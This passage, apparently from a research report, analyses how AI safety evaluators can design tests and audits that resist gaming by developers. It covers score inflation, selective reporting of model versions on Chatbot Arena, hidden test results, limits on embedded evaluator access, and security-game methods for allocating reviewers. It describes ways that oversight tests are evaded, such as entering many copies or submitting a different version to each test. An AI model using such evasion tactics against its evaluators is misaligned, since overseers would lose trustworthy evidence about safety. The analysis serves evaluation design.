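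This policy is hard to keep to because once developers have adapted to a weight of 0.59, their scores are more informative and would justify a weight of 0.74. If the evaluator then raises the weight, developers will game the test more again.

The improvement here is only 9%. As long as quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is never less than about 79% of the re-estimated one. Commitment can matter much more if developers with worse products are better at gaming or keener to do it. Frankel and Kartik consider this plausible for online sellers who pay for fake reviews. In an extreme case, using the re-estimated weight is barely better than ignoring the score, while committing to the best weight gives almost perfect ratings.

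Ball extends the model to several features and three parties. An intermediary combines the features into one score, and a separate decision-maker, such as a bank using a credit score, sees only that score. In one of Ball's examples, both features measure quality equally well, but people's ability to game feature 2 varies twice as much as their ability to game feature 1. The next table gives the best weights and errors, calculated from Ball's equations.

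| | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can game | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.3333 |
| Decision-maker sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| Decision-maker sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3765 |
| Decision-maker commits to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

The score puts less weight on feature 2 than the data would justify, which discourages gaming, and more on feature 1, which keeps the score right on average. A decision-maker who could see the features would undo this by using weights of 0.335 and 0.289. Ball proves that hiding the features improves accuracy in almost every case with more than one feature, but the improvement here is tiny. An intermediary who publishes the results for each feature alongside the total loses all of that improvement.

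### Falsifying, improving and meeting several criteria

A developer can also pass a test by making its system better. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) compares developers who can only falsify with developers who can only improve. The evaluator in the model has two criteria, and its main priority is never to approve an unqualified system.

Suppose a system has two attributes, $x$ and $y$. Criterion A requires $x$ to be at least 0, and criterion B requires $y$ to be at least $x$. Passing both tests is worth 1, and the cost of changing the attributes is the straight-line distance moved. The criteria conflict because raising $x$ helps with A but hurts with B. Banks face a similar conflict when holding more liquid assets improves one regulatory ratio and worsens another. Some European banks, which report the two ratios on different schedules, temporarily adjust their balance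 sheets around the reporting dates.

Suppose a developer can only improve its system, which starts with $x = 0$ and $y = -0.9$. If the evaluator applies both tests at once, the developer qualifies the system by raising $y$ to 0 at a cost of 0.9. If the evaluator applies A first and B later, the system passes A unchanged. The developer then moves both attributes to −0.45 at a cost of 0.64, and passes B with a system that no longer meets A. Qiu and Shan prove that when developers can only improve, applying the true criteria together is ideal whatever the costs. Every developer that finds it worthwhile to become qualified does so, and no unqualified system passes.

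If developers can only falsify, the evaluator has to raise the passing thresholds. Shifting each one by a distance of 1, the farthest any developer would be willing to falsify, excludes every unqualified system but also some qualified ones. For example, a system with $x = 1$ and $y = 1.2$ is qualified, but its developer would have to falsify by a distance of 1.21 to pass both raised tests at once, so the developer gives up. If the evaluator applies A and then B, the system passes A honestly and the developer can pass B by falsifying by 0.86. A known, fixed order therefore lets in more qualified systems and still no unqualified ones.

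A secret random order would make passing harder for everyone, which is counterproductive once the raised bars have excluded the unqualified. Qiu and Shan prove that a fixed order is at least as good in that case. When the improvement is real, a secret random order can be as good as testing all the criteria together, if the criteria don't conflict too sharply.

Qiu and Shan discuss only briefly what happens when a developer can either falsify or improve. If falsifying costs 0.2 per unit of distance and improving costs 0.5, everyone falsifies, because the evaluator rewards only the result. The evaluator then needs the raised bars and fixed order again, or it could try to make falsifying cost more than improving. Qiu and Shan suggest that closer monitoring does this for large American banks, which report both ratios daily and so have little to gain from a temporary adjustment.

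Qiu and Shan (2026), in *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, consider only falsification and add a menu of two fixed test sequences, from which the developer chooses one. No unqualified system passes either sequence, and every qualified system can pass at least one. They suggest that chatbots could help assign the tests, which puts AI in the role of tester.

### Probation and the information budget

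Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, let the evaluator keep testing for as long as it likes, as an employer does with a new hire on probation. The developer is permanently either good or bad, and only the developer knows which. At each moment the evaluator can approve, reject or pay to continue. It has two kinds of test:

- A pass test rewards good behaviour, producing a pass at rate $\lambda_G$ while the developer behaves well. A pass leads to approval.
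- A fail test catches bad behaviour, producing a failure at rate $\lambda_B$ while the developer behaves badly. A failure leads to rejection.

Good developers always behave well. A bad developer can behave badly at no cost or imitate a good one at a cost of $c$ per unit of time. If it imitates, its test results are the same as a good developer's and the evaluator learns nothing from them, so the evaluator must keep imitation unprofitable.

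Let approval be worth $H$ to the bad developer, rejection $F$, and staying on probation $V$. Imitating for a moment gives it a chance of a pass, which would gain it $H-V$, and removes the risk of a failure, which would lose it $V-F$. It doesn't imitate as long as

$$\lambda_G (H-V) + \lambda_B (V-F) \le c.$$

Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an information budget. An evaluator who tests more intensively than the budget allows learns less, because the bad developer starts to imitate. With $H = 1$, $F = -1$ and $c = 1.6$, the evaluator can afford these rates:

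| Value of probation to the bad developer | Highest pass rate, with no fail tests | Highest fail rate, with no pass tests |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.89 | 8 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.89 |

When a bad developer expects rejection, it has little to lose by failing a test, so the evaluator can search hard for failures without prompting it to imitate a good developer. The evaluator can run many pass tests when the bad developer expects approval, because a pass would gain it little.

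Equilibrium tests are almost always one-sided. Doubling the rate of either test doubles both its benefit to the evaluator and its use of the budget, so the evaluator puts the whole budget into the test that gives more benefit per unit of budget. The evaluator uses both tests only at the single level of belief about the developer where these benefits are equal.

In one of Cetemen and Dilmé's examples, approving a good developer gains the evaluator 1, approving a bad one loses it 1, and testing costs 0.25 per unit of time. Solving their equations for this case gives roughly the following policy:

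| Probability that the developer is good | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Below 31% | Rejects at once |
| 31% to 34% | Looks only for failures |
| 34% | Uses both tests until one gives a result |
| 34% to 58% | Looks only for passes |
| Above 58% | Approves at once |

When the evaluator finds nothing, its estimate moves towards 34%, rising if it was looking for failures and falling if it was looking for passes. So once testing has begun, it approves only after a pass and rejects only after a failure. These decisions are never wrong, but they take longer. Good developers wait longer when the evaluator looks for failures, and bad ones wait longer when it looks for passes.

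If imitation cost less, the budget would shrink. With $c$ between 1 and 1.5, the evaluator would drop the phase of looking only for failures. With $c$ below 1, testing would not be worthwhile, and the evaluator would decide immediately, with some risk of error.

When Cetemen and Dilmé remove manipulation from their model and give the evaluator a fixed testing capacity, the evaluator sometimes approves a developer because no failure has turned up for long enough. With manipulation, this never happens in equilibrium. As approval gets closer, a bad developer gains less from a pass, so pass tests use less of the budget and the evaluator switches to them.

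This evaluator cannot commit to what it will do later. If it could, it would keep the testing rates constant. In the example, an evaluator who thinks the developer is equally likely to be good or bad would promise to run pass tests forever and never reject. Without the threat of rejection, a bad developer gains less from imitating a good one, so the evaluator can run pass tests at a rate of 1.6 instead of about 1.27. Its expected payoff rises from about 0.105 to 0.135.

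The promise is hard to keep because, after two units of time without a pass, the developer has only a 4% chance of being good, and the evaluator would rather reject it than keep paying for tests. In other cases, the evaluator does best by committing to search for failures as intensively as possible and to withhold approval until the developer passes, even when the evaluator is almost certain that the developer is good.

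Cetemen and Dilmé consider only a fairly simple class of equilibria, and their evaluator must approve after a pass and reject after a failure. If the evaluator could ignore the results, both sides would sometimes have to randomise.

### Applying the models to AI evaluation

None of these papers models the evaluation of an AI system, and their advice carries over only if their assumptions roughly hold there.

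The evaluator must know what falsification costs to raise the bar by the right amount. In the opening example, if inflating by $x$ costs $2.5x$ instead of $5x$, a bar at 0.7 admits every system above 0.3, including those below 0.5 that don't deserve approval. An evaluator who considers both costs possible and wants to exclude every undeserving system must set the bar at 0.9. If the cost turns out to be $5x$, that bar rejects every system between 0.5 and 0.7, all of which deserve approval.

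The cost must also rise with the size of the lie. Software like Volkswagen's probably costs about as much to write whether it hides a small excess in emissions or a large one. If a developer can get any score at a fixed cost of 0.6, every developer that needs to will do so, and no passing score will separate safe systems from unsafe ones.

In these models, falsification does not change the system's true quality. But inflating an AI system's score can make the product worse, as padding does to health advice. A higher passing score would then push developers of good systems to degrade them to pass, so correcting the score for length, as OpenAI does, seems better.

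The probation model assumes that a bad developer stays bad. AI developers repair their systems during testing and update them after release, so a failure is often a reason to fix the system and test again, and an approval can go out of date. The model fits a lasting trait, such as how careful a company is, better than it fits any one version of a system.

A single scale of safety is also a simplification, since the EU code alone names four categories of risk. A bar on the total score would let a developer make up for weak protection against biological misuse with strong protection against hacking. Separate bars prevent this, but if the evaluator runs the tests in sequence, a developer could submit a cautious version for a test of harmful requests and a more permissive one for a test of helpfulness, much as the banks adjusted their balance sheets between reports. Qiu and Shan's argument for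 testing in sequence relies on bars high enough to exclude every unqualified system. An evaluator that sets its bars at the level it actually requires should run both tests on the same version.

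## Choosing which models and results the evaluator sees

A developer with several versions of a system can run them all through the same test and report only the best score. That score is accurate for that version, but it misleads an evaluator who doesn't know about the others.

### The best of ten

Suppose ten versions of a model are equally safe, and each one's score is its true safety plus random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Any single score is right on average, but if the noise is normally distributed, the highest of the ten is on average about $1.54\sigma$ above the truth. This excess is $0.56\sigma$ with two versions and $2\sigma$ with 27, so the first few extra versions increase it the most.

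An unsafe system can also pass a test by luck. If each copy has a 20% chance of passing, a developer who enters ten copies has an 89% chance that at least one passes.

An evaluator who knows the number of entries can subtract the expected excess. One who doesn't know can retest the winning version and count only the new result, because good luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second. The unsafe system then has a 20% chance of passing, no matter how many copies the developer started with.

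Selection can also bring real improvement. If the versions differ in true safety, with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the best of ten scores is on average

$$1.54\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

above the average version's true safety, and a share $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of that lead is real. If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are equal, half of it is real. Users therefore benefit when a developer tests ten versions and releases the best, but the evaluator shouldn't rely on the score that the developer used to choose it.

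### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by popularity. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores. The leaderboard shows how selection works when a good result is worth a lot to developers, though it doesn't measure safety.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could privately test many versions of a model on Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on Arena's main leaderboard, and Google had 10. Adding Arena's vision leaderboard brings Meta's total to 43. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere,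 which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

These counts show how much opportunity each developer had, but not how much it gained, because the private versions' scores were never public. To estimate the gain, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

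The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation of the noise is about 11 points, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between identical copies. A developer who tested ten identical copies and reported only the best score would then gain about 17 points on average, or about 22 points with 27 copies.

The paper's own simulations produced larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another. Either figure is well above what noise of this size would produce, so much of the simulated gain probably comes from real differences between versions. Users get that part of the gain only if the developer releases the version it tested, and Singh and colleagues note that Arena did not guarantee this.

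Private entries also give a developer more of the users' requests. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, increasing Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mix raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer with many entries can therefore learn which answers score well on the test, as well as pick the version that scored highest by chance.

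Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. Arena's organisers had already published a policy in December 2024 promising to show models to users at consistent rates, after the team first asked them about unequal treatment. The team says it still saw differences afterwards.

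Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena still offered private testing in March 2026. They argue that a developer can't benefit from lucky votes in private testing if the public score uses only votes collected after release. This is the same remedy as testing the winner again, and it removes the inflated score but lets the developer keep the extra data.

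### Entering copies in public

Developers can also benefit from noise without private testing. Hays and colleagues analyse a leaderboard where every entry is public and a developer (a "producer" in the paper) can enter any number of copies of each of its models. The copies may be identical or nearly so, such as two snapshots from the same training run. The leaderboard's operator can't tell which entries are copies.

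Each developer wants the top model in one or more categories, such as all models, open-weight models (which anyone can download) or models below a certain price. Only a developer's best entry in a category counts, so each extra copy of a model gives it another chance to come first. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or 53%.

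An extra copy of a model also competes with every other model for votes and slightly shifts their scores, which can help or hurt the developer who entered it. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and enough votes per pair, the extra chance of winning outweighs any harm from this shift. The result applies to a model with a real chance of winning a category that matters to its developer, unless the developer is almost certain to win that category anyway.

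They propose a mechanism called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer also submits a ranking of its own models. The operator calculates scores from the votes as before, then lowers some of them. If $\hat R_k$ is the original score of model $k$, the corrected score of model $j$ is

$$\check R_j = \min\{\hat R_k : k \text{ is } j \text{ or a model its developer ranked above } j\}.$$

The correction prevents a model from scoring higher than one that its own developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters the two copies that scored 1,069 and 1,052. Without the correction, its best score is 1,069. With the correction, its best score is 1,069 if it ranked the lucky copy first and 1,052 otherwise. The developer has to rank the copies before it sees the votes, so on average its best score is no higher than if it had entered one copy.

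With enough models and votes, the developer can gain only a negligible amount by entering anything other than one copy of each model, whatever ranking it submits. If developers rank their own models correctly, the correction also never increases the largest error in the scores.

However, a developer may have a reason to rank its models incorrectly. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open-weight model has a chance of winning its category. If the developer honestly ranks the closed model first, an unluckily low score for the closed model also lowers the open-weight model's score. Hays and colleagues show that correcting scores separately within each category removes this incentive, but two models may then appear in a different order in different categories. Another variant ignores the developer's ranking when one of two models is clearly ahead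 in the votes.

You-Rank-We-Rank was tested on simulated votes, with Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 used as the models' true quality. Under the current rules, submitting one extra copy moved some models up by seven or more places. The gains were largest in specialised categories such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and close to zero for the very best and worst models. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, copies gained almost nothing on average and about two places at most. Its ranking was also more accurate than the current one unless the developers' own rankings were very poor.

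The theory covers a single round in which everyone enters at once. On a live leaderboard, a developer could enter one copy, see how it does, add another copy ranked above it, and repeat this until one does well by chance. An operator would need to restrict changes to the rankings to prevent this.

A safety evaluator could use a simpler form of this idea by asking the developer, before any results come in, to name the version it plans to release. If that version fails and the developer prefers another, the evaluator should test that one from scratch.

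### When the developer designs the test

A developer can choose a test that will produce convenient results instead of choosing among results. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this kind of influence, which they called Bayesian persuasion. In their model, the developer announces a test, runs it as announced and shows the result whatever it is. The evaluator knows exactly how the test works and draws the correct conclusion.

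Suppose 300 of 1,000 systems are safe, and the evaluator approves a system if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, the evaluator rejects them all, and with a perfect test it approves only the 300 safe ones. The developer's best test passes all 300 safe systems and 300 of the 700 unsafe ones. A system that passes is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the evaluator approves all 600.

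No test could get more than 600 systems approved, because at least half of those approved must be safe and only 300 systems are safe. The evaluator's net gain, safe approvals minus unsafe ones, is zero, the same as if it had rejected every system. With the three-grade test it could design for itself, the evaluator gained 200.

A developer can get a similar effect by reporting only whether each system passed and withholding a detailed score that would have separated most of the safe systems from the unsafe ones. The evaluator could demand the detailed score if it knew it existed.

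### Not knowing how good a test is possible

An evaluator that knows the best test a developer could run can announce that it will reject anything less informative. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, ask what the evaluator should do when only the developer knows what that test is. In their model, the developer can hide a good test but can't invent one, and the evaluator fully understands any test it is shown.

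Suppose again that 30% of systems are safe. Some developers can run either a perfect test or one that is right 75% of the time, while others can run only the 75% test. Out of 1,000 systems, the perfect test passes the 300 safe ones. The 75% test passes 400, because it fails 75 of the safe systems but wrongly passes 175 of the unsafe ones. If the evaluator approves every system that passes, a developer who can run the perfect test will therefore hide that ability and run the 75% test.

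Gan and Li prove that in this setting the evaluator's best policy is a quota with a minimum standard. The evaluator announces the share of systems it will approve, lets the developer choose the test, and approves systems in order of how convincing their results are until it reaches the quota. It never approves a system that is less than 50% likely to be safe. The developer then can no longer get more approvals by running a worse test.

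The next table gives the evaluator's net gain per 1,000 systems. The average assumes that half of the developers can run the perfect test.

| Evaluator's policy | Developer with only the 75% test | Developer with the perfect test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve any system at least 50% likely to be safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quota of 400 | 50 | 200 | 125 |
| Quota of 300 | 37.5 | 300 | 168.75 |
| Know which test each developer can run, and insist on it | 50 | 300 | 175 |

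In the first row, both developers make their tests less informative until the approved systems are only just acceptable. A quota of 300 gives the evaluator nearly all the benefit of knowing what each developer can do. A quota of 400 would be better only if fewer than one in nine developers could run the perfect test.

The quota requires the evaluator to turn away good candidates. The 75% test produces 400 positive results, each 56% likely to be right, but the lower quota lets the evaluator approve only 300. The evaluator will be tempted to approve the other 100 as well, and if developers expect that, the quota stops working.

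Gan and Li also assume that an indifferent developer chooses the test the evaluator prefers. Under a fixed quota of 300, the perfect test and a blurred one bring the developer the same number of approvals. In the pessimistic equilibrium, where the developer chooses the blurred test, the evaluator's gain falls to zero. Raising the quota slightly for developers who run a better test would break the tie.

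The model also assumes that the evaluator rejects untested systems. If the evaluator would approve a system without a test, testing could only reduce the developer's chance of approval, so the developer would not test. The model therefore fits a licensing system better than present practice, in which most AI developers can release systems without an outside evaluator's approval.

### When silence counts against the developer

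A developer who has run a test may withhold the result. How well this works depends on whether the evaluator knows the result exists.

Suppose 60% of systems are safe, the evaluator approves at 50%, and a share $r$ of developers has privately run a perfect test. Developers with good results publish them and those with bad results say nothing. The chance that a silent developer's system is safe is then

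$$\frac{0.6(1-r)}{0.6(1-r)+0.4}.$$

Suppose 60% of systems are safe, developers with test results disclose them only if they show the system is safe, and the evaluator approves any system that is more likely safe than not. If a fifth of developers have results, a silent developer's system has a 55% chance of being safe, so the evaluator approves it, even though some silent developers know their systems are unsafe. If half have results, the chance falls to 43%, and the evaluator rejects every silent developer, including those who never ran a test. The decision changes when a third have results. An evaluator who knows that a particular developer has a result can avoid this problem by treating silence as bad news.

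Trade secrets complicate this, because a developer may withhold a good result for commercial reasons. But the evaluator or the public is still better off knowing that something has been withheld.

### The terms of access in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each company has negotiated its own terms. Those terms determine how much the company can influence an evaluation by choosing which models and results the evaluators see.

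Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to independence, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

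The companies differ most on scope. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR. An evaluator who can look around freely is more likely to notice things the company didn't think to offer or preferred not to offer. For one review, Anthropic also gave METR the private version of a risk report that it had published in redacted form.

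OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators, each working on an agreed topic: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and a selection of the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides any request for more access. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people for four months, also under limited access.

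OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, but safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

Anthropic and OpenAI can both influence what evaluators leave out of their published reports. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help competitors. OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

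Despite the redactions, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) expresses a reservation. It agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of this, but they are still better off than if Anthropic had written the summary, because METR's reviewers had seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

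The evaluators can also say that something is missing. METR may disclose that Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research may explain the limits of its work. These rights prevent developers from withholding information unnoticed. Outsiders can also learn from a published refusal that a more informative test was possible, which is what Gan and Li's evaluator would most like to know. Unlike that evaluator, Transluce can't respond by rejecting the model.

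OpenAI can also influence the timing. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), its protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", and the principles it published in September asked for time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that others could copy. But it also lets the developer patch the reported failures first, so the report's specific examples no longer work when it appears. The evaluator should then retest with new variants and publish both results. Anthropic must also see METR's reports before publication to redact them, which could delay them too.

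The strictest limit in Transluce's agreement is that it can't publish results from OpenAI's unreleased models, though it can examine at least one of them. Its public report will therefore cover only released models, while its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the most worrying behaviour appears in an unreleased model, the public won't learn of it from this report.

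## When the evaluator's best design can be computed

Once an evaluator has settled its terms of access, it has to choose a testing policy. With two risk areas and one test, finding the best policy took a few lines of algebra. With dozens of areas and several teams of reviewers, the evaluator needs a computer, and whether the computer can find the best policy depends mostly on what the evaluator can assume about how the developer will respond.

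### One linear program for each reply

The easiest case has one developer with known payoffs and a short list of possible replies. For each reply, the evaluator finds the best policy among those that would make the developer choose it.

In the two-area example, the evaluator tests area A with probability $p$. Undetected skimping gains the developer 2 in A or 4 in B, and causes harm of 6 or 3. That gives two problems:

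- To make the developer skimp on A, minimise $6(1-p)$ subject to $2(1-p) \ge 4p$. The condition means $p \le 1/3$, so the lowest possible harm is 4.
- To make it skimp on B, minimise $3p$ subject to $4p \ge 2(1-p)$. Now $p \ge 1/3$, and the lowest possible harm is 1.

The second result is better, so the evaluator tests A a third of the time, as before.

Both problems are linear programs, meaning that the quantity to optimise and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve large linear programs quickly. In general, let $p_a$ be the probability of using test plan $a$, and let $U_e(a,t)$ and $U_d(a,t)$ be the payoffs to the evaluator and the developer when the developer replies with $t$. For each possible reply $t^*$, the evaluator solves

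$$\max_{p \ge 0} \sum_a p_a U_e(a,t^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p_a U_d(a,t) \le \sum_a p_a U_d(a,t^*) \ \text{for all } t, \qquad \sum_a p_a = 1,$$

and then keeps the best of the solutions. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published this method in 2006. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, point out that no comparably fast method is known for Nash equilibria, even in two-player games. An evaluator that commits to a policy therefore usually has an easier calculation than one that chooses at the same time as the developer.

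### Why security games scale

The linear programs above need an unknown for each test plan, and the number of plans can still be enormous. Ten reviewers, for example, can cover ten of 100 areas in about 17 trillion ways. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) faced this problem in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* with US air marshals, who had to choose among some 27,000 domestic flights a day.

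The solution relies on the fact that payoffs in security games depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there. Plans that cover the struck target are all equally good, whatever else they cover. The evaluator therefore needs only the probability that each area is covered, which takes 100 numbers instead of 17 trillion. On random games with 20 targets and five guards, the fastest earlier method took 4.68 minutes on average, and the compact method took 0.002 seconds.

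The evaluator then has to turn the coverages into plans. Suppose it has two reviewers and wants to cover three areas 90%, 70% and 40% of the time. It can send them to the first and second areas with probability 60%, the first and third with probability 30%, and the second and third with probability 10%. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if each reviewer tests one area at a time, such a mixture always exists and a computer can find it quickly, even when some reviewers can test only certain areas.

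Kiekintveld and colleagues have an even simpler method, ORIGAMI, for cases where testing an area always helps the evaluator and hurts a developer who skimped on it. Suppose undetected skimping is worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 to the developer in four areas, detected skimping is worth nothing, and the evaluator can run one test.

1. Testing the first area 25% of the time lowers the developer's expected gain there to 6, level with the second area.
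2. Testing the first area 50% of the time and the second 33% lowers both gains to 4, level with the third.
3. Lowering all three gains to 2 would take 192% of a test, so the evaluator can't go that far. It spreads the remaining 17% to keep the three gains equal.

The final probabilities are about 54%, 38%, 8% and zero. The developer expects to gain 3.69 in any of the first three areas, so it has no reason to choose the fourth. The calculation doesn't use the harm in each area. Harm matters only when the developer chooses among the first three areas, which it values equally, and Kiekintveld and colleagues assume it picks the one the evaluator prefers.

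Kim and colleagues cite the same independence of payoffs as the reason security games are easy to compute. That independence may hold less well for AI systems than for flights, because a jailbreak found in a test of hacking may also work on requests about biology. If so, one test can protect several areas, and the evaluator can't treat each area's coverage separately.

### Where the calculation becomes hard

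Air marshals fly out on one flight and back on another, so each assignment covers two targets. AI reviewers might also test areas in groups, because the areas need the same expertise or equipment. The linear program may then produce coverages that are impossible to achieve.

Suppose an evaluator has two teams for four areas. In the time available, the first team can test either biology and hacking, or loss of control and manipulation. The second can test either biology and manipulation, or hacking and loss of control. If each team tosses a coin, each covers every area half the time, and the linear program adds the halves to get 100%. But any choice by the first team shares an area with any choice by the second, so the teams never cover more than three of the four areas. (Korzhyk and colleagues give the same counterexample with unnamed targets.)

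No simple correction is likely to solve this problem in general, because some versions of it are NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem, one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Korzhyk and colleagues prove two such results about finding the defender's best commitment:

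- If the guards differ in what they can cover, the problem is NP-hard even when each assignment covers two targets, always one from each of two fixed groups, and the game is zero-sum.
- If assignments cover three targets, the problem is NP-hard even when the guards are interchangeable and the game is zero-sum.

The table gives the full pattern, with reviewers and areas in place of guards and targets.

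| Areas in one assignment | Interchangeable reviewers | Reviewers with different skills |
|---|---|---|
| One | Fast | Fast |
| Up to two | Fast | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Because the hardness extends to zero-sum games, an evaluator can't avoid it by switching to a minimax design.

Uncertainty about the developer makes the best design harder to compute. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best randomised commitment is NP-hard in general games where the follower may be any of several types with different payoffs. With $n$ replies and $k$ types, the evaluator can solve one linear program for each way of matching replies to types, or $n^k$ in total. With four replies, that is 16 programs for two types and about a million for ten. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* adds that the problem is hard with as few as two followers, such as two developers who react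 to each other as well as to the evaluator. This is one reason to simulate a market of competing developers, as Dave and colleagues did, instead of solving it.

NP-hardness describes how the work grows with the size of the problem. It matters little to an evaluator with four risk areas and a few teams, because that evaluator can list every plan. Even for large problems, it describes only the worst cases. Kiekintveld and colleagues found that simple rules of thumb came close to the recommended coverages on realistic flight data. For AI evaluators today, estimating the payoffs is probably a bigger obstacle than the calculation.

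A developer can also neglect several areas at once. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, extends the model to attackers who strike several targets together. The number of possible replies then grows quickly. A developer who can neglect any combination of 20 areas has about a million, and one who can also decide how much work to do in each area has infinitely many.

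### Replacing the developer with its optimality conditions

Burnat and Davidson handle the developer's infinite range of replies by assuming that each extra unit of mitigation costs more and removes less harm than the last. This makes the developer's loss strictly convex, so only one mitigation plan minimizes it. That plan is the one that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. In the simplest case, the developer stops when another unit of work would cost as much as it saves. The KKT conditions extend this rule to areas where the developer does no work and to cases where it has reached its spending limit.

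The evaluator can therefore choose its own policy and the developer's plan in a single problem, with the KKT conditions as constraints. It minimises the observability gap, which is residual harm weighted by importance and by how poorly the audit observes it:

$$\min_{\pi,\,\varepsilon,\,m,\,\lambda,\,\nu} \ \sum_j w_j(1-\eta_j)\,g_j(h_j,m_j), \qquad \eta_j = \pi_j\alpha_j(\varepsilon_j),$$

subject to the limits on the follow-up shares $\pi$ and privacy budgets $\varepsilon$, and to

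$$\begin{aligned}
&\eta_j \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial m_j} + (1+\lambda)\,c_j'(m_j) = \nu_j \quad \text{for every } j,\\
&\lambda\,\bigl(B - C(m)\bigr) = 0, \qquad \nu_j m_j = 0 \quad \text{for every } j,\\
&C(m) \le B, \qquad m_j,\ \lambda,\ \nu_j \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint balances the savings from mitigation against its costs. The second line contains the complementarity constraints. Either the developer spends its whole limit $B$, or the scarcity value $\lambda$ is zero. In each area, $\nu_j$ can be positive only if the developer does no work there, and a positive $\nu_j$ means that even the first unit of work would cost more than it saves.

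This problem is equivalent to the original game, but it is still not convex. A convex set contains every point between any two of its members. The points that satisfy $\nu_j m_j = 0$ form an L shape that includes (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them. Ten areas and a spending limit make 11 either-or conditions, with up to 2,048 combinations. Fixing one combination leaves a smooth problem, but usually still not a convex one, because the policy and the developer's plan are multiplied together.

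Non-convex problems can have local optima, which are policies that no small change improves although a very different policy would be better. The earlier example with three areas has one. Area 1 was three times as important as the others, and putting all the follow-up and privacy budget there gave a gap of about 2.09. Putting everything into area 2 instead gives a gap of about 4.03, which is worse than the 3.31 from an even split, but no small change improves it. Area 1 needs both follow-up and privacy budget to be observable, so moving a little of only one there achieves nothing. Moving a little of both makes area 1 only very slightly observable, which doesn't make up for the loss in area 2. A method that only makes small improvements would therefore stay at 4.03.

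### How SPAD searches for a better audit

Burnat and Davidson's algorithm, Strategic Private Audit Design (SPAD), is a method of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Start with some division of follow-up and privacy budget.
2. Calculate the developer's best reply, which is easy because the developer's own problem is convex.
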